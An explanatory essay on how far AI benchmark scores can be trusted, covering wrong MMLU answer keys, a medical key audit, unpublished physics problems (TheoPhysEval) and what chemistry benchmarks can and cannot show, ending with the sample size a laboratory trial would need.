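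EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who gave 5,406 MMLU items to four models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 items, all twelve models chose the same option, which differed from the key. The researchers could resolve 63 of these cases. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models' shared answer was right in 61. Of the remaining two items, one had no fully correct option, and experts preferred a third option on the other.

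One of the 69 questions was how buying a Chinese-made entertainment system affects American net exports and GDP. According to the key, both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. That is the standard economic answer, because the purchase raises domestic spending and lowers net exports by the same amount.

Marking the 61 answers as correct would raise every model's score by 61 / 5,406 = 1.1 percentage points. The ranking would stay the same because all twelve models would gain the same items. Correcting the remaining errors in the answer key might change the ranking. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had corrected 85 of the keys, and the twelve models' answers had unanimously contradicted only 34 of those. On the other 51, one or more models may have matched the faulty key and received credit for a wrong answer.

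These figures also give a rough estimate of how many keys are wrong. If unanimous objection catches 40% of errors (34 of 85), the 63 it caught imply a total of about 63 / 0.40 = 158, or 2.9% of the items. This assumes that the errors MMLU-Redux found are as easy for models to notice as the rest. A perfect test-taker would then score about 97%, and about half the recorded errors of a model scoring 94% would come from wrong keys. Small gaps between models near the top of such a test are therefore mostly uninformative.

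A similar audit of medical questions is less convincing. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 answered each of 612 questions itself and then rated its answer key, without seeing how other models had answered. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, agreed that 125 keys were faulty or open to dispute. Deleting those questions raised the accuracy of all twelve models by two to three points and barely changed their ranking.

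Much of that rise would have happened even if the keys had been right, because deleting questions that models tend to miss raises their scores. Of the 612 audited questions, 552 were ones that at least one leading model had missed. The other 60 were a random sample of questions that every model had answered as the key says. Audits need such a sample because checking only questions that models missed would find just the key errors that lowered their scores.

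Agreement among models on a different answer is good evidence against the answer key but doesn't prove it wrong. The medical audit included 94 questions on which no model matched the key and at least eight agreed on another answer. The objection to the key survived review in 59 of them. In the other 35, either the models shared a mistake or the reviewer failed to see what was wrong with the key. Because models also did the auditing, only doctors could determine which explanation is right for each question.

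Errors in the answer key can matter much more on harder benchmarks, as the corrections to Humanity's Last Exam showed. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* reports that the leading physics benchmarks were nearly saturated once experts regraded the answers, so the models' lower original scores were partly due to problems with the tests.

### Unpublished physics problems

A set of new problems can avoid most of these difficulties. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 theoretical physics problems from specialists. Each problem had to relate to current research and have an unpublished answer that was easy to check and hard to guess. A leading expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. The researchers asked for the hardest suitable problems and kept those that models could solve, so the set is not biased towards models' weaknesses.

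Many contributors took a problem from one of their own recent papers and changed it. In one example, the paper gives a property of black holes in a five-dimensional universe, and the new problem is to find that property in four dimensions. A solver has to find or reconstruct the published method, adapt the equations and solve them numerically. Remembering the published answer doesn't help, because it is wrong for the changed problem.

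Five models attempted the problems with software tools, once with web search and once without:

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

This is about as strong as evidence from final answers gets. The problems are not multiple choice, so models can't get clues from the answer options. Guessing and checking is a common shortcut in chemistry, but most of these problems provide nothing to check a guess against. The weaker models' mistakes show that the changes to the problems worked as intended. For example, on the black hole problem, Gemini and GLM used the paper's five-dimensional formulas without adapting them and got the wrong answer.

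Web search made only a small difference, which suggests that the models remember much of the physics literature. Physicists also need to know published formulas, so this memory would be harmful contamination only if the models had seen the answers. Chandra and colleagues know of no public source for the answers, but some experts used AI tools to work out their solutions, so a leak is possible.

The grading slightly favoured Astra. The researchers first marked it wrong on several more problems, but when they reviewed these with the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions. Nobody seems to have checked the solutions as closely where Astra agreed with the key from the start. This would be a serious bias on most tests, but a model is very unlikely to match a wrong many-digit number by accident. The agreement after correction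 is therefore good evidence that both the corrected key and Astra's answers are right.

Astra's 49 right answers out of 50, from a single run, give a 95% interval of roughly 90% to nearly 100%. This clearly shows that Astra can do this kind of calculation, but it doesn't directly show that Astra can do chemistry. A sufficiently skilled solver can derive the answer to each of these physics problems from the theory, whereas whether a compound will cross a cell barrier depends on details that nobody can yet calculate reliably. MedChemBench's lowest scores are on questions like this.

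### Four claims and the evidence each one needs

People cite chemistry scores for claims of very different strength. Benchmark developers often leave readers to work out how a score supports a claim. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the 445 benchmark papers they reviewed gave any evidence that the test measures what its authors say it measures. Their review covers computer science conferences up to 2024, so it doesn't include ChemBench. Agreement between two reviewers of the same paper was only moderate, so the review's percentages are approximate.

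**The model answers these items.** This claim requires a correct answer key, a margin of error and a description of how the model took the test. Shortcuts and contamination don't affect it, because it is only about the score. ChemBench supports this claim and also the claim that leading models answer such items better than the chemists who took part. ChemBench does better than most papers on this second point, since only 32.4% of those in the review compared models with people.

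A score supports the claim that a model knows a topic only if the items represent the topic and the model didn't reach its answers some other way. Bean and colleagues recommend defining the range of possible questions and drawing a random or balanced sample from it. They found that 12.3% of benchmarks relied entirely on data that were easy to get. Scores should also be reported separately for each topic, and a shortcut classifier should do much worse than the model. ChemBench gives moderate support for the claim. It is broad and the models lead in every topic, but it has no published shortcut score.

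The score should also reflect chemistry and not just general ability. Larger models tend to do better at everything, so a model's chemistry score may mostly indicate its size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, proposes a statistical model that separates the two. In simplified form, it is a pair of equations:

ability = *a* × log(model size) + a part that size does not explain

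score = *b* × ability + measurement error

Social scientists' usual models leave out the language model's size, so the "ability" they estimate often just reflects size. The scaling laws that computer scientists use leave out measurement error, so they fit the quirks of particular tests. Kearns fitted both kinds of model, and one that combines them, to scores from a public leaderboard. The combined model fitted better than the social scientists' models and was better than the scaling laws at predicting scores on tests that were not used to fit it.

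The same idea can be used to check chemistry scores, although the data were not about chemistry. If ChemBench measures chemical knowledge, then among models of similar size, a high ChemBench score should predict a high score on another chemistry test better than it predicts a high score on a history test. If it predicts both equally well, ChemBench measures general ability, and describing the score as chemical knowledge adds no information.

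Kearns also hopes that combining many benchmarks will cancel out the faults of each. This works for independent faults, such as sampling noise or scattered errors in the answer key, but not for faults the benchmarks share, such as correct options that tend to be longer than wrong ones.

To show that a model can reason about new molecules, a test needs molecules the model has not seen, answers it has to write itself, and questions it can't answer without the structure. The model's answers should also stay the same when a molecule is written in another way. ChemBench's multiple-choice format makes it weak evidence for this kind of reasoning, and short-answer tests such as ChemIQ are better suited to measuring it.

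Changes in accuracy with molecule size are also informative. If a model traces a structure atom by atom with a 2% chance of a mistake at each step, it will complete 10 steps without error 82% of the time, but 30 steps only 55% of the time. In ChemIQ, o3-mini's accuracy at matching the atoms of two strings fell as molecules grew, as expected from step-by-step work. Recall could produce a similar decline, because small molecules tend to be more familiar. Comparing familiar and unfamiliar molecules of the same size would separate the two explanations.

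For current models, the claim is well supported if it means reading and assembling structures, as MedChemBench's 95.4% suggests, but much weaker if it means predicting how a new molecule will behave. In ChemIQ's easier version of that prediction task, a model sees the values for seven related molecules and has to predict the value for an eighth. Real compounds often break simple rules, but a program generated these values from one, so a model that finds the rule can get the answer exactly.

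**No exam score, however high, can establish that a model is useful in a laboratory.** Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed use complete real-world tasks. OpenAI says that constrained problems like those in FrontierScience, its collection of over 700 expert-written science questions, do not capture everything scientists do in their daily work. It also says that MedChemBench results do not establish whether models can discover drugs or improve laboratory decisions. Chandra and colleagues, who report the most impressive results, say that current models are poor at choosing interesting problems and at changing direction when a problem proves too hard, but they base this on their own experience and have not measured it.

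An experiment on chemists' decisions would establish whether a model is useful. Researchers could randomly assign projects to two groups, with chemists in only one group using a model to help choose which compounds to make. Colleagues who don't know which group chose a compound would then test it. The researchers would compare the share of compounds that work in each group, along with the time and money spent.

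Such a trial needs many compounds to give a clear result. Suppose that 10% of the compounds work without the model and 20% work with it, which would halve the number a laboratory has to make for each success. With 50 compounds in each group, we would expect 5 successes without the model and 10 with it. The standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a real doubling could easily be mistaken for chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the trial would need about 200 compounds per group. Researchers can add 200 questions to a benchmark in an afternoon, but making and testing 400 compounds can take a laboratory many months.
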